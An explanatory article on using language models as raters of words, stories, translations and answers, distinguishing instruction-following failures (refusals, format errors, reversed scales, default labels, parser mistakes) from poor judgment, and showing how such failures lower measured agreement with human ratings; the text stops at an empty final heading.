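# When language models rate like people: telling failures to follow instructions from poor judgment

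## What is a language model asked to do when it rates?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers increasingly use language models as raters, giving them an item and written instructions and getting back a score, label or preference, as they would from a person. They check the quality of these ratings by comparing them with human ones. A poor match may mean that the model judges poorly or that it did not follow the instructions, and the measure of agreement can be the same in either case.

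In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (2014), Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman had Americans recruited online rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They defined a concrete word as one that refers to something people can experience through the senses or through action, and an abstract word as one that gets its meaning from other words. Their own example of an abstract word was "justice", which nobody can explain by pointing, so a rater who has read the instructions should rate it at or near 1. For models, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends a shorter prompt. It names the two ends of the same scale, gives three sample words for each (such as "hope" for 1 and "blackbird" for 5), inserts the word to rate and ends with an instruction to answer with only a number.

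Person and program then have the same five things to do:

1. Recognise that someone wants a rating.
2. Find the criterion, which is concreteness and not, say, familiarity.
3. Judge the item: how far can one experience justice directly?
4. Map that judgment to the scale, with abstract at the low end.
5. Write an allowed answer and nothing else.

Only the judging step in the middle concerns how concrete justice is. Judgment competence is the ability to tell items apart on the criterion, whatever form the answer takes. The other steps involve carrying out the rating instructions, the text that states what to judge, which criterion and scale to use, and what form the answer should take. A response that does not carry them out is an instruction-following failure, even if the model could have judged the item well. Sometimes a failure fits both categories. Conde and colleagues point out that their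 prompt does not define concreteness and so relies on the model already having the concept. A model without it would fail to apply the criterion as instructed, which could fairly be called a lack of competence too.

Human raters can get one step of the task right and another wrong. In 149 of the word lists completed for Brysbaert and colleagues, 2.5% of the total, the ratings correlated strongly and negatively with older norms for the same words. The researchers concluded that these raters had used the scale upside down, and reversed their scores. These raters could tell concrete words from abstract ones, but without the correction their scores would have looked worse than random guessing. Far more raters misapplied the criterion. The instructions stressed that hearing, taste and action count as experience, yet "deafening" scored 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, close to the abstract end of the scale.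 Raters had apparently relied on what they can see and touch.

The rating scale and the form of the answer can also cause problems for models. Conde and colleagues warn that without sample words for the extremes, a model may keep all its ratings between 2 and 4. Some scales also run in an unexpected direction. For example, the prompts in *Machine individuality* (2026) keep the wording that human raters saw, including a scale on which 1 means excited and 9 means calm. Answering in the right form is harder for a model than for a person, because a model can produce any text. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT models the same instructions for rating metaphors that human participants had received, but also told them to reply with only the rating, because the models tend to be wordy. In the runs they controlled by program, they also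 limited the output to a single token, the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit.

### Predicting text and following instructions

The trouble with answers comes from how developers build language models. Given a text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often by a weighted draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A base model has been trained only to make this prediction, on very large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3, the company's best-known model at the time, was trained to predict the next word of Internet text rather than to do what a user wants. In an example from Fortune (2022), GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same sort.

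This is a reasonable prediction, since requests often appear in lists of similar requests, such as questionnaires. After the line "How concrete is the word justice?" a document may well continue with "How concrete is the word mercy?" A base model that writes this has continued the text plausibly, but its output doesn't show how it would rate justice. Even asking for one of two fixed answers does not always produce one of them. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, show a case in which the instructions call for "yes" or "no" but the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, predicts some other word.

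An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to carry out requests. OpenAI had people write examples of good responses and rank several model outputs from best to worst. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce responses that the second model scored highly. The rankers preferred the tuned model's responses to the original GPT-3's, even when the tuned model was more than a hundred times smaller. OpenAI says tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. If so, a base model's bad ratings are weak evidence about its judgment. But OpenAI inferred this from the amount of training and did not measure how well either model rates words or essays.

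Tuning does not help with every task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 survey questions about the economy. The base models were given an interview transcript to continue, and the tuned models were told to play a participant. In all three pairs, the base model's spread of answers was closer to that of real respondents. For the largest pair, the average error was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the tuned one, where 0 means identical distributions. When asked to estimate the percentage of respondents giving each answer directly, the tuned models mostly did better. The prompts differed between the two kinds of model by design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning on judgment. But it does suggest that a base model can be useful even if it follows instructions badly.

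### Two uses for model ratings

Developers of text-writing systems want scores for what their systems write, but human graders are slow and hard to rehire. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave three English teachers and four models the same questions. Each rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early and weak model, for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance, on scales from 1 to 5. The teachers and the two strongest models preferred the human stories on all four scales. The other two models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference, although both had received training meant to help them follow instructions. The procedure also differed between teachers and models, since the teachers picked a number from five options, while the models wrote freely and a script extracted the number.

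Psychologists and linguists use ratings for a different purpose. They choose materials for experiments using norms, which are average human ratings of words or phrases. Norms are expensive to collect, and those of Brysbaert and colleagues took more than four thousand participants. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) offers machine ratings for 126,397 English words and 63,680 longer expressions, after finding a correlation of .8 with human concreteness ratings for such expressions. Researchers doing this work often choose models as much for their ability to follow instructions as for their knowledge. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), for instance, uses the instruction-tuned versions of its larger models for this task to get reliable ratings in a consistent format.

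Surveys are a variant of this second use. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each artificial respondent has a persona description and answers 100 questions from the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. The model has to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, not just the average, and no single answer counts as correct.

### Measuring agreement with people

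Four measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items on which two answers are identical | A model gives the human label to 70 of 100 stories: accuracy is 0.70. |
| Pearson correlation (*r*) | How closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | A model rates every word exactly one point above people: *r* = 1, though no rating matches. |
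| Spearman correlation (*ρ*) | The same for rank order alone | People average 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.9 for four words and a model answers 1, 2, 3 and 4: *ρ* = 1, while *r* = 0.80. |
| Cohen's kappa (*κ*) | Agreement beyond chance: observed minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement | Two raters each call half of 100 stories good and agree on 80, where chance would give 50: *κ* = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. |

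Accuracy means little without a baseline. Haller and colleagues had models predict how members of the Swiss parliament had answered seven questions from the members' answers to sixty others. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama got 83.9% right on average, which is impressive mainly because always guessing the majority answer would have got 61.6%.

Chiang and Lee measured agreement with a correlation because it isn't affected by how strict or lenient a rater is overall. They used Kendall's tau, a relative of Spearman's correlation that counts how many pairs of items two raters put in the same order. For human-written stories, the tau between the teachers and text-davinci-003, one of the two strong models, was 0.38 for relevance but only 0.14 for grammar. Chiang and Lee suspect that the model applied a different standard from the teachers, rather than judged grammar badly, because the instructions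 never stated what counts as a grammatical error. One teacher objected to the grammar ratings of ChatGPT, the other strong model, because it counted punctuation mistakes as errors.

The three teachers barely agreed about which stories were likable, which also limits how closely any model can agree with them. Conde and colleagues therefore use the correlation between separate groups of human raters as the yardstick, and regard 0.8 or 0.9 as reliable. All these measures use only the finished ratings, so none of them shows at which of the five steps a rating went wrong.

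### Competence, performance and confounds

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one under study, so that either could have produced the result. The ability to follow instructions is a likely confound when researchers compare different models' judgment, because newer, larger and more heavily tuned models tend to be better at both. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's ratings of how easily a word calls up a mental image had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings, while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.91. They link the gain to GPT-4's training on images. A better grasp of the rating instructions could also raise the correlation, and OpenAI had published little about how the two models differ. However, across 18 rated properties, GPT-4 had improved most on those closest to vision. This supports their explanation,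 because a general gain in following instructions would not obviously produce that pattern.

Linguists and psychologists have dealt with the same difficulty for decades. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. People forget how a sentence began, get distracted, or change plans halfway through, so their speech is evidence of what they know but never a direct reflection of it.

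Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), applied the distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, so the dropping may come from poor motor control. Changing the test to remove such an obstacle can reveal a hidden competence or strengthen the evidence that it is missing. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees only lacked the vocal tract for speech taught one of them sign language. It learned some words but never the grammar, which made a real lack of competence more credible. Firestone asks for the same care with machines and mentions that a program may "misunderstand" its task. Firestone's examples come mostly from image recognition, but the reasoning applies closely to ratings. An instruction to reply with only a digit can be a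 task demand, the psychologists' term for a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested.

The distinction between failing to follow instructions and judging poorly matters only for some purposes. A company that needs essays graded can't use a model whose ratings don't reflect its good judgment. But for claims about what a model can tell apart, or what can be learned from text alone, a failure to follow instructions is very weak evidence of a limit.

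Researchers who collect ratings from people already act on this. Brysbaert and colleagues scattered 29 control words through each list to catch raters who ignored the instructions. They removed about 4% of the data because answers were missing, a rater had given every word the same number, or a rater had stopped before the hundredth word. They also removed lists in which the ratings of the control words bore little relation to the older norms, and lists from non-native speakers and from anyone whose ratings correlated below .1 with the average of the other raters. In total, they discarded about one in six of some 2.4 million ratings. The .1 cutoff probably excluded a few sincere raters with unusual judgments as well as careless ones.

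The researchers could replace people who failed such checks, and they reposted lists until nearly every word had at least 25 ratings. Evaluators can't replace the model they are testing. If they keep all its responses, they compare an unscreened rater with a screened crowd. If they discard its ratings because they correlate too weakly with everyone else's, they lose the disagreement they set out to measure.

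## What does a failure to follow rating instructions look like?

Model ratings, like the human ratings in the concreteness study, can fail visibly or silently. A visible failure, such as a refusal or a missing number, can be seen in the output. A silent failure is an allowed rating that doesn't follow the instructions. Only visible failures lower the valid-response rate, which is the share of outputs from which an evaluator can read an allowed rating. The agreement statistics include silent failures along with real judgments.

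The table matches each kind of failure to the step of the rating process that fails. The example outputs are invented. Unless the table lists another task, the model has to rate how concrete the word "justice" is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

| Kind of failure | Example output | Step that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | | |
| Continuing the text | "How concrete is the word honesty?" | Recognising the request |
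| Answering the question being graded | "Tokyo", when the task is to grade a pupil's answer about Japan's capital | Recognising the request |
| Refusing | "I have no senses, so I can't rate this." | Writing an allowed answer |
| Prose without a number | "Justice is a rather abstract idea." | Writing an allowed answer |
| Leaving the scale | "0" | Mapping the judgment to the scale |
| **Silent** | | |
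| The same number for every item | "3" for "justice" and "3" for "blackbird" | Could be any step |
| An arbitrary number | "4" at the first attempt, "1" at the second | Could be any step before the last |
| Preference for a label or position | "Correct" for every pupil's answer, or "A" for whichever text comes first | Usually mapping |
| Wrong criterion | "5", because "justice" is a familiar word | Finding the criterion |
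| Scale read backwards | "5" for "justice" and "1" for "blackbird" | Mapping the judgment to the scale |

Some responses that fail to follow the instructions still show the model's judgment. A model that calls justice "a rather abstract idea" has judged the word well but hasn't answered in the requested format.

### Visible failures

The clearest early cases come from machine translation. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had nine GPT models score 106,758 translated passages on scales such as 0 to 100. GPT-2 and Ada, the weakest of the GPT-3 models they tried, never gave a score in the allowed range. Ada sometimes wrote its own key to the scale, in which 1 stood for "perfect meaning and grammar" and 2 for "excellent meaning", a plausible continuation of a text that has just described a scale. Another reply was "This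 sentence does not have a score." Kocmi and Federmann concluded that the two models were not powerful enough to understand the prompts, so the results don't show whether the models could tell a good translation from a bad one.

The number of invalid answers from Babbage and Curie, two somewhat stronger GPT-3 models, depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described only the two ends of the scale, Babbage gave 750 invalid answers, or 0.7%. When it also described two points in between, Babbage gave 89,599, or 84%. A possible reason is that Babbage repeated the descriptions ("Some meaning preserved") instead of giving a number, as Ada tended to do with this second wording. Curie's highest count was 95,131 invalid answers, on a version of the same prompt without a human reference translation.

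The valid answers were hardly more useful. Kocmi and Federmann averaged the scores for each translation system and checked how often the averages put two systems in the same order as human experts did. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right. Babbage got 39% right with the wording that produced almost no invalid answers. A model can therefore give valid answers more than 99% of the time even though its ratings carry no information about quality. GPT-4 gave no invalid answers on the prompts for which the researchers counted them, and it ordered about nine in ten pairs correctly.

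Refusals are different, because a model that refuses has usually recognised the request. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) told 21 models how one person had helped or not helped another, and asked whether the first person was "good" or "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote "I cannot provide a judgment of 'good' or 'bad'", and pointed to the limited information. Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that the assessment "depends on various ethical perspectives and personal values" and listed some of them. Both models refused more often when the person had not helped, or when the prompt was vague about the costs and benefits of helping. Dropping refusals therefore leaves fewer items overall and a smaller share of these cases.

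Chiang and Lee saw the same behaviour when they asked ChatGPT how enjoyable a story was. It sometimes replied that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and they regenerated the response until it gave a rating. The refusal was arguably the more accurate answer, and the eventual rating may be closer to an estimate of what people enjoy.

When developers ask current models for a bare number, visible failures can be rare. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) told seven models to grade answers with a single integer from 1 to 10. The researchers could not read a valid score in 0.9% of outputs from GPT-4.1 and 2.6% from Llama 3.1 8B, with the other five models in between. Some of these outputs gave a verbal grade such as "Score: high", some an interval such as "7–8", and some a number off the scale, such as 0 or 11. In the rest, the model reached the output length limit before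 it gave a score.

Other recent counts are much higher:

- Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and could not read 5.8% of them.
- *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check the output of other models, and 9.7% of the labels were missing because the checking failed, more often with smaller models.
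- *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect yes-or-no judgments, could not read 7.1% of 84,088 replies.

Models varied widely around the average in *AMEL*. Qwen3 30B gave an unreadable reply 28.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, did so 22.3% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 4 of 8,190 cases. Size and general ability are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will give readable answers in a particular set-up.

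The same model can also give readable scores on one task and often fail to on another. In an informal forum test from 2025, the tester asked ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether responses to 200 prompts were competent and complete, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always gave a readable score in the work of Xu, Li and colleagues, gave no judgment in 45% of cases. The tester read every reply by hand and accepted odd formatting, so strict automated parsing can't explain the gap. But half of the prompts were harmful requests, and a model trained to avoid such material may have declined to answer because of the content rather than because it misunderstood the task.

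### When the program that reads the answer is at fault

Instead of reading thousands of outputs, evaluators usually write a short program, called a parser, to find the ratings, and its errors can be mistaken for the model's. In a study by Pires and colleagues, Llama 2 13B answered that its opinion of a man who had refused to help "would be 'bad'", then mentioned what makes a good person. The parser accepted only answers that contained exactly one of the words "good" and "bad", so it counted this one as invalid. In another case, the prompt ended by telling Gemma 2 27B to answer only "good" or "bad", and the output began "and nothing else", as if to complete the instruction. The word "bad" followed in a new paragraph, but the parser checked only the first. A human reader would have found a verdict in both replies.

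A parser does less harm when it loses a rating than when it records one the model didn't give. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), one model answered trivia questions and a second marked the answers. The first count was 190 correct, none incorrect and 10 retracted. This meant a perfect initial score for the answering model, which was not believable for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The parser had been matching parts of words, so it read "incorrect" as "correct". Matching whole words and checking for "incorrect" first fixed the error, which would otherwise have made the marking model seem to approve every answer.

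Chiang and Lee's parser deleted phrases such as "out of 5" and then took the first number in the reply, which carries a similar risk. Ada made up its own key to the translation scale, beginning with "0 = no meaning preserved". A parser of this kind would have recorded a 0, the worst possible score, for a translation that Ada had not rated.

Asking for a stricter format does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) asked models to return their verdicts as JSON, a standard format for structured data. Some replies broke the format, and others were correctly formed JSON with nothing in it. An evaluator who checks only the format would count these empty replies as valid.

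### Silent failures

Chiang and Lee's two weak models, T0 and text-curie-001, barely separated stories by people from stories by GPT-2, but they failed in opposite ways. On every question, Curie's average ratings fell between 2.82 and 3.23 on the five-point scale and differed by at most 0.05 between human and GPT-2 stories. T0 used the whole scale, but its ratings apparently depended little on the story. It rated every story three times, and all three ratings were identical for only 4% to 10% of the stories. Three numbers drawn at random from 1 to 5 would be identical 4% of the time.

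Chiang and Lee attribute the failure to poor judgment, concluding that training a model to follow instructions does not make it able to assess stories as experts do. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, since a model that ignored the question and wrote some number would produce much the same data. The translation study used the same version of Curie, and its results give some support to both explanations. With one prompt, most of Curie's answers were invalid, so it can't be relied on to follow rating instructions. But when it had to choose one of five quality labels, it gave only 12 invalid answers and still ordered fewer than half of the system pairs correctly, so answering in the right format did not reveal good judgment.

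An evaluator can detect random ratings by asking the same question twice, but this doesn't reveal a stable bias. Zhang and Martinez had models judge, ten times per item, whether an answer to a reasoning problem agreed with the reference answer. Gemma 3 1B accepted 79% of the wrong answers and 88% of the right ones, so it hardly told them apart. Yet its ten verdicts on an item were nearly always the same, and together they carried about as much information as 1.1 independent verdicts.

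Some models in the forum test chose one label even more often. Ghost 7B answered "1" in 98% of cases, while the human judge did so in 57%. Its answers matched the human judge's 57% of the time, the same rate as a program that always prints "1".

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) described a less obvious case in *Judging the Judges*. They gave models reference answers and had them mark quiz answers as correct or incorrect. They then replaced the quiz answers with the single word "Yes" or "Sure", which was always wrong. Several models still marked many of these as correct. Llama 2 70B was the most notable example, although it had agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Some models also rejected answers copied word for word from the references.

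Their tentative explanation is that an answer unrelated to the question confuses the model about what it should mark, so it marks one of the reference answers instead. This would be a failure to recognise the request, closely related to answering the quiz question. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to say "correct" whatever the answer. Thakur and colleagues estimate that when Llama 2 70B failed to reach the right verdict by judging, it said "correct" 99% of the time. However, the models mostly rejected answers that just repeated the question, which they would have accepted if they said "correct" to everything. Reordering the reference answers, which should make no difference, also changed the verdicts of most of the smaller models more often than those of the larger ones.

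More recent models seem less prone to extreme one-sidedness. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how evenly 25 current models spread their answers, because a model that always says "yes" would look perfectly consistent however the prompt was worded. On its measure, 0 means a single label for every item and 1 means an even split between two labels. The lowest value was 0.881, or a split of about 70 to 30. On a five-point scale for coherence, every model used at least four points. None of the models therefore gave every item the same answer, but a model could spread its answers evenly and still assign them to the wrong items.

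#### The wrong criterion or the wrong end of the scale

A rating can depend on the item and still measure the wrong thing. Xu, Li and colleagues asked models to rate the quality of an answer and added a note saying, for instance, that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Such notes lowered the score by an average of 1.56 points out of 10, although human raters who compared the answers with and without the note saw practically no difference in quality. Llama 3.1 8B was not simply passing on the reviewers' opinion, because notes reporting that most reviewers *liked* the answer also lowered its scores, by 0.46 points. The prompt didn't specify whether such notes should count, so this is a milder failure than ignoring an explicit rule.

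Reading the scale backwards should produce a strong negative relation with human ratings, as it did for the people in the concreteness study. A negative relation alone is weaker evidence of this mistake. On a set of hard problems, Zhang and Martinez also withheld the reference answers, so the models had to solve each problem before marking it. All seven models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. They had not confused the two labels, because the same models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on the same problems when they could see the reference answers. It is more likely that persuasive wrong answers misled them, which is a failure of judgment.

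A model can also apply the scale in the right direction but use a narrower range of it than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model and human scores for 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The models could still tell weak essays from strong ones, so the error was largely in how they converted that judgment into scores. Such an error would barely affect a measure based on rank order.

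### Ambiguous cases

The hardest output to interpret is the same rating every time. A model that always answers "3" may have ignored the items, or it may have assessed them and found no difference. A person who couldn't tell good stories from bad would also have good reason to choose the middle of the scale. Curie's ratings fit both explanations.

A model that is really judging the items can still give nearly constant ratings when the items are alike. In the translation study, GPT-4 gave a score of 95 to about 60% of the passages when it had no reference translation. Many of the translations were good, so the high scores were partly accurate. Unlike Curie's, GPT-4's deviations from its most common score followed quality, even though 95 looks like a default answer. Better translation systems received 95 more often, and GPT-4 put 88% of the system pairs in the right order.

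Unused points on a scale raise the same doubt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two judges given the same five-point scale. One uses all five points, and the other uses only 3, 4 and 5. The second judge may be avoiding low scores out of habit or applying a lower standard, or it may have found nothing terrible in the sample. An instruction to rate from 1 to 5 doesn't require a judge to use every number.

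A model may also approve too many outputs because it lacks skill. In *Beyond Consensus*, 58% of the valid outputs were recognised as valid by all 14 models, but only 2% of the invalid ones were recognised as invalid by all 14, and about a quarter were missed by every model. The models may have been inclined to approve, but mistakes can be hard to find, and a model that finds none will approve the output even without that inclination.

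How an evaluator resolves the ambiguity can determine what a study finds. In a study by Pires and colleagues, Llama 2 7B rated people who had helped as good in every case, and people who had not helped as good in about 84% of cases. The researchers treated these answers as the model's social norm, a rule for judging others, and simulated a society that followed it. Cooperation collapsed because nobody lost their reputation by refusing to help. But the model may have answered "good" by default, since it is the more pleasant of the two words in the prompt and came first. It is also unclear whether the model had any training in following instructions, because the paper lists it under the name of its base version in one place and its chat version in another. If "good" was mostly a default, the simulation was based on a norm that the model never applied.

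## How much can such failures lower measured agreement with people?

Suppose a model rates 1,000 words for concreteness. It follows the instructions for 600 of them, and those ratings correlate at 0.7 with human ratings. For the other 400, it writes an allowed number that has nothing to do with the word. The correlation over all 1,000 words may then be only 0.42. A model that always follows the instructions but judges less well could also reach 0.42, so an evaluator can't distinguish the two models by the correlation alone.

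### Deriving the loss

The covariance of two sets of ratings measures how far they rise and fall together. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation. Let c be the share of the model's ratings that follow the instructions, and let ρ be the Pearson correlation of these compliant ratings with human ratings. The compliant ratings have mean m and standard deviation s. The other ratings have mean n and standard deviation t, and they don't depend on the word being rated. The model is equally likely to fail on every word.

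Only the compliant ratings rise and fall with the human ones. The covariance is therefore c·ρ·s·h, where h is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The variance of all the model's ratings combines the spread of the compliant ratings, the spread of the others and the distance between the two means:

c·s² + (1 − c)·t² + c·(1 − c)·(m − n)²

Dividing the covariance by h and by the square root of this variance gives the observed correlation r:

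r = c·ρ·s / √[c·s² + (1 − c)·t² + c·(1 − c)·(m − n)²]

If both kinds of rating have the same mean and standard deviation, the square root equals s and the formula reduces to r = c·ρ. With c = 0.6 and ρ = 0.7, r is 0.42. Otherwise, the loss depends on what the model writes when it doesn't comply. The table uses the same c and ρ and assumes a 1-to-5 scale on which the compliant ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

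| What the model writes in the other 40% of cases | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 every time | 0.54 |
| Unrelated numbers with the same mean and spread as the compliant ratings | 0.42 |
| Each number from 1 to 5 equally often, at random | 0.35 |
| 1 every time | 0.34 |
| Its real judgment, on a reversed scale | 0.14 |

A constant 3 does the least harm because it equals the average of the compliant ratings and adds no spread. A constant 1 is far from that average, so it adds a lot of variation unrelated to the words. The reversed scale breaks the assumption that the other ratings don't depend on the item, because they depend on it in the wrong direction and cancel part of the good ratings: (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 0.14.

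Whatever unrelated numbers the model writes, the observed correlation can't exceed ρ·√c, the value for a constant 3. If an evaluator observes a correlation of 0.42 and knows that 60% of the ratings were compliant, the compliant ratings must have had a correlation of at least 0.54 with human ones.

Without knowing c, the evaluator can't recover ρ from r. In the simple case where r = c·ρ, an observed correlation of 0.42 fits full compliance with a ρ of 0.42, 80% compliance with a ρ of 0.53, or 42% compliance with perfect judgment. Evaluators can count visible failures, but silent ones are hard to detect. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) found in simulations that, even in surveys of people, random answers are difficult to tell from attentive ones.

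Spearman's correlation and Cohen's kappa also shrink to c times their value if the unrelated ratings use each point or label as often as the compliant ones do. Accuracy falls towards the level of guessing rather than zero. If two labels are equally common, a model that complies in 60% of cases and is right in 90% of those, but guesses in the rest, has an accuracy of 74%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that compliance doesn't depend on the item. In the study of cooperation by Pires and colleagues, two models refused more often to judge people who had not helped. Failures that depend on the item can even raise the correlation. If a model writes "1" by default, but mostly for words that people also find abstract, it will appear to judge those words well.

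### What to do with invalid outputs

Unlike a silent failure, an invalid output leaves a gap in the data that the evaluator has to decide how to treat. For example, a model might be asked to give each of 100 items one of five labels. It gives a valid label for 60 of them, and 48 of those match the human label.

| Treatment | Agreement | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count invalid outputs as wrong | 48% | An unusable answer is as bad as a wrong one |
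| Drop them | 80% | The model would have done equally well on the missing items |
| Replace them with random labels | 56% | The model would have guessed on the missing items |
| Retry once, then count as wrong | 67% | Each retry has the same chances as the first attempt |
| Report bounds | 48–88% | Nothing about the missing items |

Counting invalid outputs as wrong suits a company that wants to use the model as it is, but it is a poor measure of the model's judgment. Dropping them measures judgment better, but only if the dropped items are no harder than the rest.

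Replacing the 40 missing labels at random adds 8 correct ones on average, or one in five, but chance could easily make it 5 or 11, so the result depends partly on the random draw. The advantage is that every model ends up with the same number of ratings, and a model that never gives a valid answer scores 20%, the same as random guessing, instead of 0%.

An evaluator can fill some gaps with the model's own answers by retrying, as Chiang and Lee did when ChatGPT refused to say how enjoyable a story was. In the example, a retry turns 24 of the 40 invalid outputs into valid ones, and 80% of those are right. If the evaluator kept retrying until every item had a label, agreement would reach 80%. Retrying only works if the output varies between attempts. When the software always picks the most probable token, a retry returns much the same reply.

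Computing bounds is the only way to handle the missing labels without guessing what they would have been. The lower bound assumes that all 40 would have been wrong, and the upper bound assumes that all would have been right. Bounds are often too wide to be useful, as they are here, but their width shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing labels.

Even a modest share of invalid outputs can matter when the effect under study is small. *AMEL* found that earlier messages in a conversation shifted yes-or-no verdicts by 0.17 standard deviations, excluding the 7.1% of replies that its parser could not read. Counting every unreadable reply as the answer least favourable to this finding reduced the shift to 0.025, and counting every one as the most favourable answer raised it to 0.32. Neither extreme is likely, because each requires all the unreadable replies to lean one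 way. The direction stayed the same, but the size of the effect was much less certain than its existence. The average shift was about five percentage points, less than the share of missing replies. Unreadable replies were also more common when the model saw an item without earlier messages (9.7%) than after mostly negative ones (6.3%).

Xu, Li and colleagues had a better case for dropping invalid scores in their study of biased judges. Fewer than 3% of each judge's scores were unreadable, and each kind of failure was equally common, to within one percentage point, whether or not the researchers had altered the input to bias the judge. The missing scores were therefore unlikely to distort the comparison between altered and unaltered inputs.

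Format failures have almost disappeared in some recent set-ups. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a single judge model made 486,620 grading calls and returned the requested format in at least 99.99% of them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counted unreadable verdicts as safety failures, but none of its 72,620 verdicts was unreadable, so this rule did not affect the result. These counts cover only visible failures, and unreadable replies are still common in other set-ups, such as the one in *AMEL*.

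### How dropping can flatter a model

The table compares two models with identical judgment. Both are right on 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard items they answer. Model A answers every item, while Model B answers all the easy items but only 10 of the 50 hard ones. Model B therefore has 60 valid labels, 48 of them correct, as in the example above.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items: right / answered | 45 / 50 | 45 / 50 |
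| Hard items: right / answered | 15 / 50 | 3 / 10 |
| Agreement, invalid outputs dropped | 60% | 80% |
| Agreement, invalid outputs counted as wrong | 60% | 48% |

Dropping the items model B left unanswered makes it look 20 points better than model A, and counting them as wrong makes it look 12 points worse. An evaluator could instead compare the models fairly on the 60 items that both answered, where both should score about 80%. However, neither model could reach 80% on the full set.

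A correlation can also rise if a model answers mainly when a word is clearly concrete or clearly abstract. Those words are further apart on the human scale, so they are easier to put in the right order. If this makes the standard deviation of the human ratings 1.5 times as large, a correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.65, even though the model's errors on individual words are as large as before.

Some evidence suggests that models fail more often on hard material. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a parser could not find a model's answer to exam questions. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 0.1% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. For Ministral 3 8B, the rates were 0.0% and 25.0%. EuroLLM 1.7B, a very weak model, showed the opposite pattern, with 97.6% on the school questions and 83.0% on the graduate-level ones. The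 two tests differ in more than difficulty, and neither involves ratings, so these results don't prove that the hardest items go missing within a single set of ratings. But they give evaluators a reason to check for this before dropping failed responses.

Dropping images without a readable answer probably helped one model in *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models measure tumours and anatomical angles and distances in medical images. Among models without special training for the task, MiniMax-M3 had the smallest average error on angles, 17.9 degrees, but that average covers only the 48.6% of images for which the researchers could read an answer from it. MiniMax-M3 measured 8.5% of all the images to within 10% of the correct angle, behind four other models without special training, the best of which reached 20.9%. The missing answers explain only part of this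 drop in rank. Among the angles it did answer, it was within 10% about 17% of the time, which would still have placed it behind two of those four.

Yao and colleagues used both kinds of measure because there is no obvious error to assign to a missing measurement. MedVision's *Benchmark pipeline overview* explains that recording an error of 0 would reward the model for not answering, while an infinite error would make the average infinite. But when a model has to draw a box around an organ, a missing answer can sensibly score 0, the same as a box that misses the organ completely. Ratings on a scale present the same difficulty as measurements. An evaluator can count a missing label as a disagreement, but a correlation needs a number for every item, and there is no number that stands for "wrong".

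### How much of the poor performance was due to format?

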